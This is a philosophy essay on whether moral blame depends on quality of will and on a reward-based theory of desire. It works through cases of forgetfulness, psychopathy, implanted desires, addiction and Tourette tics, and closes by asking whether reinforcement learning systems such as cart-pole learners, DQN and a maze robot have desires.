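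Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Alessandra may deserve blame for leaving a dog in a hot van at all, if that was careless. If it wasn't, she still has to get the dog to a vet and apologise to her children, and we would think badly of her if she shrugged it off. People can owe these things for harm they caused without ill will or indifference. This reply doesn't explain everything people feel about the case, but it seems better than blaming a devoted owner because a thought didn't occur to her.

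People can also fail to act when they haven't forgotten anything. Arpaly describes Seth, who is severely depressed and misses a meeting that he has moral reasons to attend, though not because he would rather watch television. She suggests that he has a gut-level expectation, like Homer's about the candy bar, that nothing he does will do any good, even though he doesn't believe that going would be pointless. She compares him with a woman who is too frightened to step onto a glass bridge but happily lets her children run across it. If Arpaly's explanation is right, Seth cares as much as before but his expectation stops him from acting on that concern, so he has at least a partial excuse.

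Whether this excuse works depends on what desires are. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that a good result would still be as rewarding for Seth as ever, so his desire for it is intact. On Pober's theory, to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding. If Seth's gut feeling is only that he will fail, Pober can agree that Seth still wants to succeed. But if his gut feeling is that success itself would be worth nothing, then on Pober's theory he no longer wants it, and he has lost his good will as well as his motivation.

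### Psychopathy

Suppose a man with psychopathy persuades a widow to give him her savings. He knows that she will lose her home and be miserable, and this makes no difference to him.

Arpaly sets psychopaths aside in her paper on unusual behaviour, but she does say that to be morally indifferent, someone must be able to grasp the thing he doesn't care about. Her cats don't care whether they damage her computer, but they aren't morally indifferent, because they lack a concept of property and a full concept of damage. This man understands very well what savings, homes and misery are, so he seems to be indifferent in her sense and to deserve blame.

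The obvious objection is that the man may understand what misery is without understanding that it is ever a reason not to do something. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* divides responsiveness to reasons into recognising them and being able to act on them, and reports that the main doubt about psychopaths is whether they recognise them. Dana Nelkin goes further and argues that we can't properly call such people cruel. If that is right, what the man does to the widow doesn't even reflect badly on his character in the way that cruelty would.

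Talbert argues that a general ability to make judgements about reasons is enough for showing disregard. The man has no idea of moral standing, so he can't think "the widow's moral standing is no reason to stop". But he can weigh reasons for and against a plan and judge that nothing about her is a reason to stop. Nelkin's side can answer that failing to respect someone isn't the same as disrespecting her, since a falling rock doesn't respect her either. But this seems to overlook that the man, unlike the rock, has considered what will happen to her and gone ahead.

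David Shoemaker thinks it is a mistake to look for a single verdict. According to a review of his book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that some people who can express good or ill will are suitable targets for some responses but not others. He divides responsibility into three kinds, which concern a person's character, judgement and regard for others. On this approach, we might despise the man for what he is like and still doubt that it makes sense to resent him, because in resenting him we demand a kind of regard that he can't give.

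Arpaly and Schroeder can accept part of this, since they already distinguish what an action shows about someone from whether others may hold him to account. But they have a good reason not to require that he recognise moral reasons as such. Huck gets credit for responding to Jim's humanity without realising that it is a moral reason. If people don't need that recognition to deserve praise, it is hard to see why they need it to deserve blame. Huck can respond to other people's suffering, though, whereas the man may be unable to. The account implies that this inability doesn't excuse him, since otherwise people would have a better excuse the less capable they were of caring about others.

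It is unclear how many people this dispute affects. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* suggests that anyone who can govern their own life rationally can also understand moral considerations and act on them. If so, someone who couldn't grasp moral reasons would have wider problems with reasoning, and both sides might agree to excuse him at least partly because of those problems.

### Implanted desires and control

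Nobody chooses their own intrinsic desires, and in principle someone else could implant them. Alfred Mele imagines that manipulators secretly turn a woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson, the leader of a murderous cult. Suppose they do this overnight, and the next day she injures a stranger because she wants him to suffer. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, she acts out of ill will and deserves blame.

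Many philosophers think this can't be right. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, calls their view historicism and opposes it. The argument for it is simple:

1. People are fully responsible for acting on a desire only if they are responsible for having it.
2. Beth isn't responsible for having her new desires.
3. So she isn't fully responsible for acting on them.

It follows that Manson could deserve full blame for an attack while Beth didn't, even if they had exactly the same thoughts and motives.

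The first premise is too strong. A father doesn't choose to want his daughter to do well. Even if he had, it would have been because of something else he wanted, and we could ask whether he was responsible for that desire. Taken strictly, the premise would remove nearly all praise and blame. Historicists therefore usually defend something weaker. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the view that what matters is whether the manipulators bypassed a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her values. Defenders of this view don't think that bypassing always removes responsibility, since everyday influences may bypass these capacities too. Suppose a man has given up snacks but still wants one several times a day. Secretly giving him one more such desire would hardly excuse him for eating a biscuit.

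The weaker view explains why Beth seems different from someone who grew up cruel, because he has had years to reconsider what he learned as a child. But suppose Beth also has years, thinks hard about her new values and approves of them. She has now used her capacity to assess them, but by the standards the manipulators gave her. If this is enough to make her responsible, it is odd that the manipulation should matter so much on the first day and so little later. If it isn't enough, the same doubt applies to everyone who judges their upbringing by the standards it gave them.

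Talbert thinks blame responds to how someone weighs what she wants against how it will affect others. The stranger can correctly judge that Beth wished him harm without knowing how she came to wish it. The reward theory supports this, because if the manipulators have made other people's suffering raise Beth's learning signals, she really does want people to suffer, however that came about.

Blame also doesn't seem to require control over the desire itself. In *Involuntary Sins*, Adams (1985) holds that people can deserve blame for jealousy, hatred and contempt, although they didn't choose these states of mind. Talbert adds that disapproving of a desire doesn't normally excuse someone for acting on it. A man who breaks a promise because some trivial pastime tempts him may dislike being so easily tempted, but his desire didn't force him to break it.

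Learning about someone's past often changes how people feel about them. Talbert discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who suffered terrible abuse as a child. Readers who learn about his childhood find it hard simply to condemn him, because he is also a victim. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that people can pity Harris for his childhood and still blame him for what he did as an adult, and that his past may still matter to how harshly anyone should treat him.

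Beth's case is harder if the manipulators change her back the following night and she wakes up horrified by what she did to the stranger. If blame depends on the desires she acted on, she still seems to deserve it, although she now has no ill will at all. This is much more difficult to accept than blaming her while she was still dangerous. Arpaly and Schroeder might say that the woman who attacked the stranger was, in the relevant sense, a different person. But they would then need to explain how much someone's desires can change before she stops being answerable for what she did, since people who reform in the ordinary way can still deserve blame for their past.

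## Addiction and tics

*In Praise of Desire*, by Arpaly and Schroeder, compares a parent who leaves his small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does the same to watch a football match. As Richard Holton says in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most of us condemn both parents but think a little worse of the football fan, because we treat addiction as a partial excuse.

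A case much like the first happened to the journalist David Carr, who ran out of cocaine one night while he was looking after his baby twins. In his own account, which appeared in The Week's *The last word*, he couldn't bear to leave them at home, so he drove them to his dealer's house. He decided he would need ten minutes at most and left them asleep in their snowsuits. National Review (2008) quotes him as saying he was gone "Hours not minutes," and when he got back he could see their breath.

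Schroeder and Arpaly discussed Carr in a 2013 chapter, *Addiction and Blameworthiness*. According to Perring, in *Addiction and Self-Control*, they concluded that he felt no malice toward his daughters and was no less loving than other parents. This conclusion is surprising given what Carr did, and it depends on their theory of desire.

### Why the milder verdict is a problem

If people deserve blame according to what they want, the cocaine-addicted parent looks very blameworthy. He seems to want the drug far more than he wants his children to be warm and safe. He doesn't want them to suffer, so he has no ill will, but he appears extremely indifferent to their welfare.

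On the rough model of blame from the case of the man who refuses to hide a family, giving in to a strong pull shows less indifference than giving in to a weak one. This would give the addict an excuse, but it would give the same excuse to a parent who was fanatical enough about football. Few people would think better of him for explaining that he had wanted to see the match more than anything.

Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the milder verdict is a mistake. Instead, they deny that the addict wants the drug as much as his behaviour suggests:

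1. How much blame people deserve depends on their intrinsic desires.
2. Part of what drives an addict to take a drug is not an intrinsic desire.
3. So his behaviour exaggerates how much he wants the drug compared with how much he cares about his children.
4. So he may be less indifferent than a football fan who does the same thing.

This fits one explanation of why people are lenient toward addicts. Monterosso (2023) argues that scientific accounts can change how free an addict seems by tracing the behaviour to mechanisms that observers see as peripheral to the person. But an impression that the craving is peripheral is not enough to support the second step. Arpaly and Schroeder give two arguments for it, one about habit and one about predictions of reward.

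### Addiction as habit

A man who absent-mindedly drives to his old address doesn't want to go there. An addict might also light a pipe out of habit, because he is on his usual sofa at the usual hour. If so, lighting it is weak evidence of how much he wants the drug now.

Many addiction researchers also give habit a central role. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* describes the theory of Trevor Robbins and Barry Everitt, on which people first take a drug for the sake of its effects. With repeated use, their surroundings come to trigger the behaviour directly, whatever its consequences. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a review of addiction research, restates the theory and links the change to a shift in control from the lower part of the striatum to its upper, outer part. (The striatum is the main input area of the basal ganglia.)

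*Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* explains two standard tests for habit. Researchers make the outcome of an action worthless, or they break the link between the action and the outcome. If the behaviour continues anyway, they count it as a habit.

Carr's trip to the dealer probably fails both tests. He phoned ahead, chose a dark place to park and estimated how long he would be. If the dealer had told him there was no cocaine, he would presumably have stayed at home. Habit might explain how he behaved once he had the drug in his hand, but it doesn't explain well why he left the twins in the car, which is what we blame him for.

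Addicts also often respond to consequences. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, discusses studies of addicted pilots and doctors who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test. Between 80 and 90% of them abstained. Noggle is more interested in the remaining 10 to 20%, who kept using drugs although they knew it threatened their careers. The habit theory is more plausible for them, though a person can fail to respond to a threat without acting automatically.

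Holton has two objections to the habit argument. The first is that purely habitual behaviour, such as a nervous tic, is fairly easy to stop once someone notices it, whereas noticing an addiction does little to weaken it. This underestimates how stubborn habits can be, at least as addiction researchers understand them. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, which defends their criticism of the idea that compulsion explains addiction.

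Holton also objects that cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it becomes habitual. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that habit is not an excuse in itself. A man who sneers at his wife out of habit formed the habit by sneering at her, and he would probably have broken it if he had cared more about her feelings, so the habit is evidence of indifference. But we can then ask why the cocaine parent did nothing about his own habit before it endangered his children, and Arpaly and Schroeder can't simply answer that it was a habit.

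### Predicting too much reward

The argument from prediction starts with how learning normally stops. Once someone expects a value of 2 from a snack worth 2, the learning signal is zero and her expectation stops rising.

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whatever reward the brain was expecting. As a crude model, suppose that a dose is worth 2, but the dopamine signal after a dose never falls below 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the brain's estimate of a dose's value keeps rising by 0.2 each time, even after it reaches 2. Thirty doses later the estimate is 8, although a dose is still worth only 2.

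On the reward theory, the addict's desire for cocaine then has a strength of 2. The other 6 units come from an inflated prediction, which pushes him toward the drug without making him want it more. If his concern for his children has a strength of 5, he cares about them more than he wants the drug, even though he leaves them in the car. Seth, the depressed man, has the opposite problem, because his gut-level expectation is too low.

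Schroeder's earlier view was more extreme. In a 2010 paper that Noggle quotes, he wrote that addicts, insofar as their addictions move them, "are moved by forces other than desires". In the book, he and Arpaly accept that addicts want their drugs for their own sake. They say only that the force behind the behaviour is "out of proportion" to the desire, as Pober quotes them.

Pober cites Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's 1998 review of dopamine as the evidence for over-prediction. The review included an experiment on rats that had lost up to 99% of the dopamine in two areas of the brain. According to Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, such rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, their faces showed the normal signs of liking it, and they could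 still learn to dislike a taste.

Robinson and Berridge combine this with the finding that, in some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for years after they stop. So they want the drug more, even if their liking for it stays the same or declines. The system overreacts in bursts rather than constantly, for example when someone sees a pipe or vividly imagines taking the drug.

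This is good evidence that addicts can be driven toward drugs out of all proportion to how much they enjoy them, but it isn't direct evidence that their brains over-predict reward. In fact, Berridge and Robinson concluded in 1998 that dopamine isn't needed for learning to predict rewards. Pober says he is "translating" their results into the language of expected and received reward. Philosophy News' *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* also treats the theory that the drug's predicted value keeps growing as a rival to Robinson and Berridge's theory, not a restatement of it.

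Arpaly and Schroeder might say that it doesn't matter which theory is right, since on both, something besides received reward pushes the addict toward the drug. But if the dopamine system mainly makes things attractive, the extra attraction looks like a desire, which weakens the addict's excuse.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't excuse everyone who takes drugs. According to figures Robinson and Berridge cite, only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs when young stop on their own by their thirties or forties. A parent who takes cocaine a few times a year and leaves his children in the car to get it seems no better than the football fan.

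Holton isn't convinced that the cravings are out of proportion to the desire. He says that a strong desire, when unsatisfied, takes up more and more of a person's attention, and that this is what a craving is. On this view, the addict's cravings show that he wants the drug very much.

To answer him, Arpaly and Schroeder need evidence that the reward actually received from the drug is closer to 2 than to 8. Addicts often get little pleasure from their drugs, but how much an addict says he enjoyed a drug doesn't show how large the reward was. On Schroeder's own theory, pleasure depends on how well things go compared with what one expected, so even an addict who expects 8 and receives 8 should feel no pleasure. If he expects 8 and receives only 2, he should be badly disappointed, unless the drug's direct effect on dopamine hides the disappointment.

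### Self-control as a rival explanation

Holton thinks people excuse addicts because addicts seem to be struggling against something hard to control. Suppose one father is drawn to cocaine and another to a football match. Each father's concern for his children has a strength of 5, and he can add 2 by exercising self-control. A push of 8 toward cocaine will win even if the first father tries his hardest, but a push of 6 toward the match will win only if the second doesn't try. We assume that nobody's desire to see a match could be overwhelming, so we conclude that the football fan didn't exercise the self-control he had.

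This explanation allows the addict's push to be just a desire. It also allows for self-control when the desire to do right has temporarily faded, which Holton thinks may be when people need it most. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that people exercise self-control only because they want to, and that an addict who resists for his children's sake shows good will. But they would still be adding self-control to an account that was supposed to need only desires.

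To help decide between the explanations, suppose a real football fanatic's desire to see the match also has a strength of 8. On Holton's explanation, he has as good an excuse as the addict. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny this, because only desire is pushing him. I suspect most readers would start to wonder whether he was ill, and would excuse him a little. If so, Holton has the better explanation. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, also argue that addiction is psychologically similar to ordinary temptation in important ways, which makes a sharp moral difference between the two less likely.

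However, the self-control explanation needs an account of what addicts can't control. *Addiction as a Disorder of Self-Control* acknowledges that many addicts act deliberately and respond to ordinary incentives. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, therefore look for a position between the two. Noggle points out that an addict with a stash of heroin will usually wait if a police officer is nearby, so the desire isn't irresistible. A desire also isn't compulsive just because it is stronger than it should be, since someone who eats too many doughnuts has a desire like that without being compelled.

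Noggle suggests that an addict's motivation is unusual because it persists. Most motivations disappear when people see that acting on them would be disastrous. A driver hurrying to get through a traffic light loses the urge to keep going when he sees brake lights ahead, so he doesn't have to resist it. Similarly, the thought that the children could freeze should end a parent's urge to go and watch football. In an addict, the urge may survive that thought and gradually wear him down. Burdman, in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, agrees that addictive desires cause trouble because they survive what would normally undermine a desire and keep coming back, not because they are irresistible.

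This explains the difference between the two parents better than the force of their urges alone. The fan's urge should have vanished when he thought of the car, but it didn't, which suggests he wasn't much moved by the danger to his children. The addict's urge might have survived no matter how much he was moved. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, because it is a reason to think the addict's action shows less indifference. They would then no longer need to show that his brain over-predicts reward.

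Others think that difficulty matters in its own right. According to Perring, Gideon Yaffe thinks we can resent an addict for hurting people and still treat him more sympathetically than someone else who did the same, because addiction makes his life harder. *Responsibility and Addiction* argues that quality of will alone can't explain addicts' responsibility. It says that some quality of will theories distinguish between unwilling addicts by how much effort they make.

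### How Pober's theory removes the excuse

Pober accepts that addiction inflates expected reward. But he identifies desire with expected reward, so on his theory the addict wants the drug as much as his behaviour suggests. The table compares the addict with a football fanatic who feels an equally strong urge.

| | Received reward | Expected reward | Strength of desire on the reward theory | Strength of desire on the revised theory |
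|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine parent | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Football fanatic | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If both men's concern for their children has a strength of 5, the reward theory implies that only the fanatic wants something else more than he wants his children to be safe. The cocaine parent would have stayed at home without the extra 6 units. On the revised theory, both men want something else more, and there are no extra units. They therefore deserve the same blame if blame depends only on their desires.

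Pober takes no position on whether the quality of will account is correct, and he thinks there are probably other ways to excuse addicts. But Arpaly and Schroeder can't use one obvious excuse, that the drug implanted the desire, because on their account Beth deserves blame for acting on desires that manipulators gave her overnight. On the reward theory, they can at least point out that the manipulators changed what Beth finds rewarding, whereas cocaine mainly changed what the addict's brain predicts. Pober's theory doesn't allow this distinction.

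This is a weak objection to Pober even if addicts do deserve a partial excuse, because self-control or the persistence of addictive urges could provide the excuse instead. It is more of a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder. Their argument makes a parent's guilt depend on a disputed detail of how the reward system produces desire, namely which side of a subtraction desire is on, and it seems that guilt shouldn't depend on that.

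### What a tic owes to desire

Tourette syndrome is a neurological condition that causes sudden movements or sounds called tics. Blinking and throat clearing are common tics, and a few people shout obscenities. Philosophers usually assume that nobody deserves blame for a tic because nobody can help it. In *Moral Responsibility and Tourette Syndrome* (2005), Schroeder replied that they overlook what having the syndrome is like. People with Tourette syndrome often experience their tics as freely chosen and responsive to reasons. Someone can sometimes hold back a tic until she has left the room.

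It doesn't always feel this way. Masotti and Conway (2024), in *When Do People Have an Obligation Not to Tic?*, describe an urge to shout so powerful that a person can't resist it even though she knows others will judge her. They add that if she explains that she couldn't help it, people may start to see her as a mechanism, but if she takes responsibility, she accepts blame for something she didn't intend.

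Schroeder compares Sarah, who has Tourette syndrome, with Dale, who behaves in exactly the same way because of bad habits from his upbringing. Dale seems to deserve blame and Sarah doesn't. Schroeder uses the difference to argue against the action-based theory of desire:

1. Sarah's tic can be something she chooses to do, so we can't excuse her simply by saying that she had no choice.
2. It still seems wrong to judge her tic as we would judge the same behaviour in someone else.
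3. If a desire is just a motivation to act, her urge to tic is a desire, and her tic expresses what she wants as much as anyone's action does.
4. So a desire isn't just a motivation to act.

Schroeder thinks the neuroscience makes this conclusion reasonable. He traces tics to the basal ganglia's failure to inhibit movements, so Sarah can feel a strong urge to shout a word even though shouting it is not a reward for her. *Clinical Features That Evoke the Concept of Disinhibition in Tourette Syndrome* (Kurvits, Martino and Ganos, 2020) discusses the same idea of a failure to inhibit movement. On the reward theory, the urge is a motivation without a desire, much like the 6 extra units that motivate the addict.

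But the comparison with Dale is awkward for the argument about addiction. If habit weakens the connection between an action and what someone wants, Dale should have an excuse too. Schroeder could say that Dale deserves blame for not caring enough to break his habit. He and Arpaly need the same reply for habitual cruelty, and it again raises the question of why the addict didn't break his habit.

Desire may still be part of the cause of a tic. Holding a tic back is uncomfortable, and Sarah may let it out partly because she wants relief. The quality of will account then implies that she can sometimes deserve blame. Suppose her tic is to fling out an arm, and she feels it coming while standing next to a toddler. If she could easily step away but doesn't bother, she shows some indifference to the child. If she has been holding the tic back for an hour and can't do so any longer, she shows little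 or none. If she shouts an insult because she wants to hurt a colleague and then blames her condition, the insult isn't a tic and she acts out of ill will.

Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* tries to explain such cases without the reward theory. On this view, an action belongs to someone in the way that responsibility requires only if she would, on reflection, approve at least slightly of acting on the motive behind it. Gorman's Theresa occasionally has an urge to slap her boss. She isn't angry with her boss, and she gives the urge no weight when she considers what to do. If the urge made her slap her boss anyway, the slap would not be hers in the relevant sense. But a murderer who decides to go to the gym and then gives in to his wish to kill is responsible, because he approved of that wish to some degree. Approving of acting on an urge merely to get rid of it is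 not enough.

This handles Sarah's tic well. It may be less lenient towards Carr, who seems to have seen something in favour of getting the cocaine. The main difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder is Huck. As Arpaly reads him, he thinks his sympathy for Jim is a weakness, and he might not approve even slightly of acting on it. If so, protecting Jim would not be his own action in Gorman's sense, and he would lose the credit that Arpaly wants to give him.

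### Whether the account of blame needs the reward theory

Arpaly and Schroeder concede that a moral psychology based on desire might be unpromising if desire were merely an impulse to act. On this crude action-based theory, Sarah's urge to tic is a desire, and the strength of the addict's desire is measured by how strongly it moves him to act. Combined with the quality of will account, this theory implies harsh verdicts on both of them.

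Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's version defines a desire as a state whose function is to produce action. It does better with tics if it treats them as failures of inhibition. Its implications for addiction are less clear because, like a heart that beats too fast, a desire that a drug has made abnormally strong may still count as what it was.

On a pleasure-based theory of desire, an addict who no longer enjoys his drug wants it less than he seems to, which can excuse him. But Arpaly gives the example of a woman who keeps giving to charity while severely depressed. If helping people no longer pleases her, the theory implies that her good will has faded, yet Arpaly thinks she deserves the most praise of all.

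So the reward theory has the advantage of letting Arpaly and Schroeder excuse Sarah, partly excuse the addict and still praise the depressed woman. But they say that science should tell us what desire is, and if so, ordinary judgements about blame shouldn't count for much in the theory's favour. Schroeder's argument from Tourette syndrome relies on a judgement of this kind.

The account of blame can also stand without any theory of desire. In *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, Arpaly explains good will as caring about the things a moral person cares about, which is enough for most of her cases. A colleague who forgets everyone's emails doesn't show indifference by forgetting yours, whatever desires turn out to be. But she leaves addicts out of that paper, and for Seth's depression she has to borrow the idea of a gut-level expectation from Schroeder's work on desire. In Carr's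 case, we need to know more than how much he cared about his daughters. We also need to know whether the force that took him to the dealer's house was a measure of what he cared about. A defender of the account who gives up the reward theory will need another way to answer that.

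## Whether reinforcement learning systems have desires

The reward theory allows that machines could have desires. Computer scientists have built many programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, a method they call reinforcement learning. Such programs presumably feel no pleasure, and many have no body, but the theory requires neither. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder requires only that a creature's abilities to represent and to learn be "appropriately related", and elsewhere he allows for inorganic parts.

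Fred Dretske, whose account of desire Schroeder developed, wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, according to Butlin. Dretske argued that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds the argument surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed computer networks that learn. Reinforcement learning makes Dretske's claim about learning hard to defend, because a programmer writes the learning rule, but what the program ends up doing depends on what happens to it.

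### What a machine would need

For a machine to desire P on the reward theory, it has to meet four requirements:

1. It can represent P.
2. Its representing P, and not merely the fact that P, adds to the reward it receives.
3. The received reward contributes to a signal that drives reward-based learning.
4. It is still organised in this way.

On the reward theory, a river has no desires because it represents nothing. An ordinary thermostat may represent the temperature, but it has no desires because it doesn't learn. A man whose brain has stopped treating sweetness as a reward no longer wants sweet things, however much he once did.

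The representation requirement is the easiest to overlook. A drug might raise a sleeping man's learning signals by acting directly on his brain, but it doesn't follow that he wants the drug, because he hasn't represented it. A rough test is to blindfold the learner and see whether the thing still affects his reward. If Juan dances with his eyes shut and doesn't notice his partner's smile, the smile has no effect on his reward. So when he does see the smile, it affects his reward through his representation of it.

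### A program that balances a pole

Tan, who wrote a 2019 thesis in computer science and philosophy at Brown University, applies the theory to a standard machine learning exercise. A pole is attached by a loose hinge to a cart on a track, and a program has to keep the pole upright by moving the cart in either direction. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used this task in 1983 to test an early version of the actor-critic method.

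The program has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor receives a list of numbers describing the situation, such as the angle of the pole, and chooses which way to push the cart. At first it chooses more or less at random. The critic estimates how much reward each push will bring, and the actor tends to choose the push with the higher estimate. After each push, the program subtracts the critic's estimate from the actual reward and uses the difference to correct the estimate.

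Suppose the pole is leaning to the right, and the critic's estimate for pushing right is 0.5. The actor pushes right, the pole straightens, and the reward is 1. The signal is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate rises to 0.6, and the next time the pole leans right, the actor is a little more likely to push right.

This is clearly learning from reward. But a sceptic might say that the numbers mean something only to the programmer, and that the program itself represents nothing. Tan answers this objection using the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which holds that the content of a representation depends on how a system uses it to perform a task. The account has three conditions.

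First, the system must produce some outcome robustly, meaning in a range of circumstances. The trained program straightens the pole whichever way it leans. A program that always pushed right would manage this only if the hinge stopped the pole from tipping left. Second, some process must have stabilised this success, so that it isn't luck. A ball bouncing around in a box may always escape through a hole eventually, but nothing has stabilised that outcome. Natural selection can stabilise success, and so can learning from feedback, which is how the program was trained. Third, the system must contain states that correlate with conditions outside it, and it must exploit those correlations.

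Tan applies this last condition mainly to the learning signal, which correlates perfectly with the difference between actual and expected reward because the program calculates it as that difference. This seems too easy, since both quantities are inside the program and Shea's condition is about the outside world. The number for the pole's angle is a better candidate, because it varies with how the pole is leaning and the program succeeds by using that correlation. If Shea is right, the program probably represents whether the pole is upright.

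Tan also argues that the number r, the received reward, represents something as a reward, because of its place in the subtraction. If the program calculated V − r instead of r − V, it would come to select the pushes that produced less reward than predicted. This shows that r functions as received reward. But for Arpaly and Schroeder, received reward can't be mistaken and so doesn't represent anything. Their theory requires the representation of the upright pole to contribute to r, and Tan's argument doesn't show that it does.

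### Who works out the reward

Tan describes the critic as working out the reward from the new list of numbers after each push. If it did, representing the pole as upright would add to the reward, and the program would want the pole to be upright. But most programs of this kind don't work like that. In OpenAI's version of the task, which Tan refers readers to, the learner receives its points from the simulator, which awards 1 point for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track.

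This version fails the blindfold test. If an engineer cut off the learner's information about the angle, the learner would soon drop the pole, but it would keep receiving 1 point per step until then. The learner uses the angle to work out how many more points it is likely to get, which is its expected reward.

Butlin points out in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that in standard reinforcement learning the reward signal is an input to the agent, whereas organisms have to infer how rewarding the things they perceive are and generate the signal themselves. Butlin cites Barto's suggestion that the textbook "agent" corresponds to something inside an animal's mind, not to the whole animal.

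Tan could reply that if the learner corresponds to only part of an animal, we should compare the whole animal with the learner and the scoring code together. This works well for some machines, such as a robot that balances a real pole. Its camera estimates the pole's angle, and its own code turns the estimate into points. If someone holds a photograph of an upright pole in front of the camera, the robot gets its point even though the real pole is on the floor. The robot's representation of the angle determines whether it gets the point, so the robot meets the requirement.

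It works less well for the simulation. The number that the simulator checks is the pole's angle, not an estimate that could be wrong, because the simulated pole has no other angle. So even for the larger system, the fact that the pole is upright is what adds to the reward.

The larger boundary also needs justification. If a woman watches the robot and presses a button to reward it whenever the pole is upright, her perception of the pole contributes to the reward. But we wouldn't include her in the robot, and if we did, the resulting desire might just be hers. Richens, Rowland and colleagues (2025) argue that agency is relative to a frame of reference. If the same is true of desire, there may be no single answer to whether the robot has one. That would be a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder, who think desire is a natural kind like water, because whether a glass contains water doesn't depend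 on where we draw a boundary.

Schroeder's phrase "appropriately related" may help distinguish between reinforcement learning systems. In a brain, the same perception of a smile can affect reward, guide the person's next action and change what they do later. A robot whose scoring code and actor share one camera and one estimate of the angle is organised in much the same way, unlike a learner that gets points from a separate program it can't access.

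### Agents that may have no desires

Butlin also starts from Dretske, but asks which machines are agents. On Dretske's account, a system acts if it has learned to respond to something in its environment, as the bird learned to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, an agent. AlexNet has presumably learned to output "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

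AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the program gets the correct answer after each attempt. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. Suppose that going left in a game earns nothing at first but leads to a room with 10 points, while going right earns 1 point and leads to no more points. DQN can learn to go left because its learning rule passes credit for the 10 points back to the earlier move.

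Butlin proposes that an agent is a system that has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to over a whole episode. This excludes a program that chooses among slot machines if its choices never change the situation it faces. It also excludes a program trained by supervised learning to copy every move DQN makes. The copy behaves just like DQN, but its learning process was never sensitive to what the moves led to.

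*Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects to calling trained programs agents so freely. It recommends the neutral term "policy" until someone finds out how a program works, for example by discovering that it plans toward a goal it represents. Butlin fairly replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning in the moment, so it would be hard to tell them apart by such reasoning alone. But *Think carefully* seems right that we can't tell from the training method alone what, if anything, a program is aiming at.

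A system can be an agent in Butlin's sense without having desires in Arpaly and Schroeder's, and vice versa. DQN is an agent, but it gets its reward from the game's score, much as the pole-balancer gets its points from the simulator. A creature that could only watch the weather and learn to see it better would have desires on the reward theory but would not be an agent.

The gap is smaller for programs that plan. R-Max, one such program that Butlin describes, records what tends to follow each action and how much reward each situation brings. It then works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and starts on the best one. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model to search ahead in this way can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

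On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, acting for a reason requires both beliefs and desires. R-Max's record of consequences is a good stand-in for beliefs. Its record of rewards is a less obvious stand-in for desires, because it contains predictions that experience can correct. Whether R-Max acts for reasons in their sense therefore depends on whether an intrinsic desire can be a prediction of reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder disagree with Pober about that.

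### The coin and the exit

A hypothetical robot that learns to find its way through mazes shows how much this disagreement matters for machines. The robot's own code gives it 1 point whenever its camera detects that it has reached the exit, and a gold coin lies at the exit throughout training. Then someone moves the coin into a side passage, and the robot drives past the exit and stops at the coin.

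Suppose that the robot's expectation of reward has become attached to the coin and not to the exit.

| | Expected reward | Received reward | Wants it, on the reward theory | Wants it, on the revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the side passage | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Exit without the coin | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

The coin corresponds to Homer's candy bar, and the exit to Marge's frog legs. On the reward theory, the robot wants to reach exits even as it drives past one. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain why it drives past as they might explain Homer's behaviour, by saying that the robot wants the exit and wrongly believes that the coin marks it. But a simple robot may have no such belief. Training may have only connected the sight of a coin with a high estimate of reward, without creating a state that links coins to exits. The revised theory fits the robot's behaviour more naturally.

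This verdict doesn't follow automatically from the revised theory, though. On Pober's theory, monkeys want the juice and not the light that predicts it, so if the coin is only a sign of the exit, the robot wants the exit. We might be able to tell which it wants by watching what it does at the coin. If it looks for the exit, the coin was probably a sign. If it stays there, and its estimate of reward was highest for the moment of reaching the coin, it seems to have expected the coin itself to be rewarding. An engineer may be able to read this estimate directly from the robot, but nobody can do that with Homer.

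A third possibility is that the actor keeps steering toward coins when the critic no longer predicts any reward from them. This could happen in most actor-critic programs because, unlike in Tan's simplified one, the learning signal adjusts the actor's dispositions directly. The robot would then be like the man who drives to his old address after work, and neither version of the reward theory implies that the robot wants the coin.

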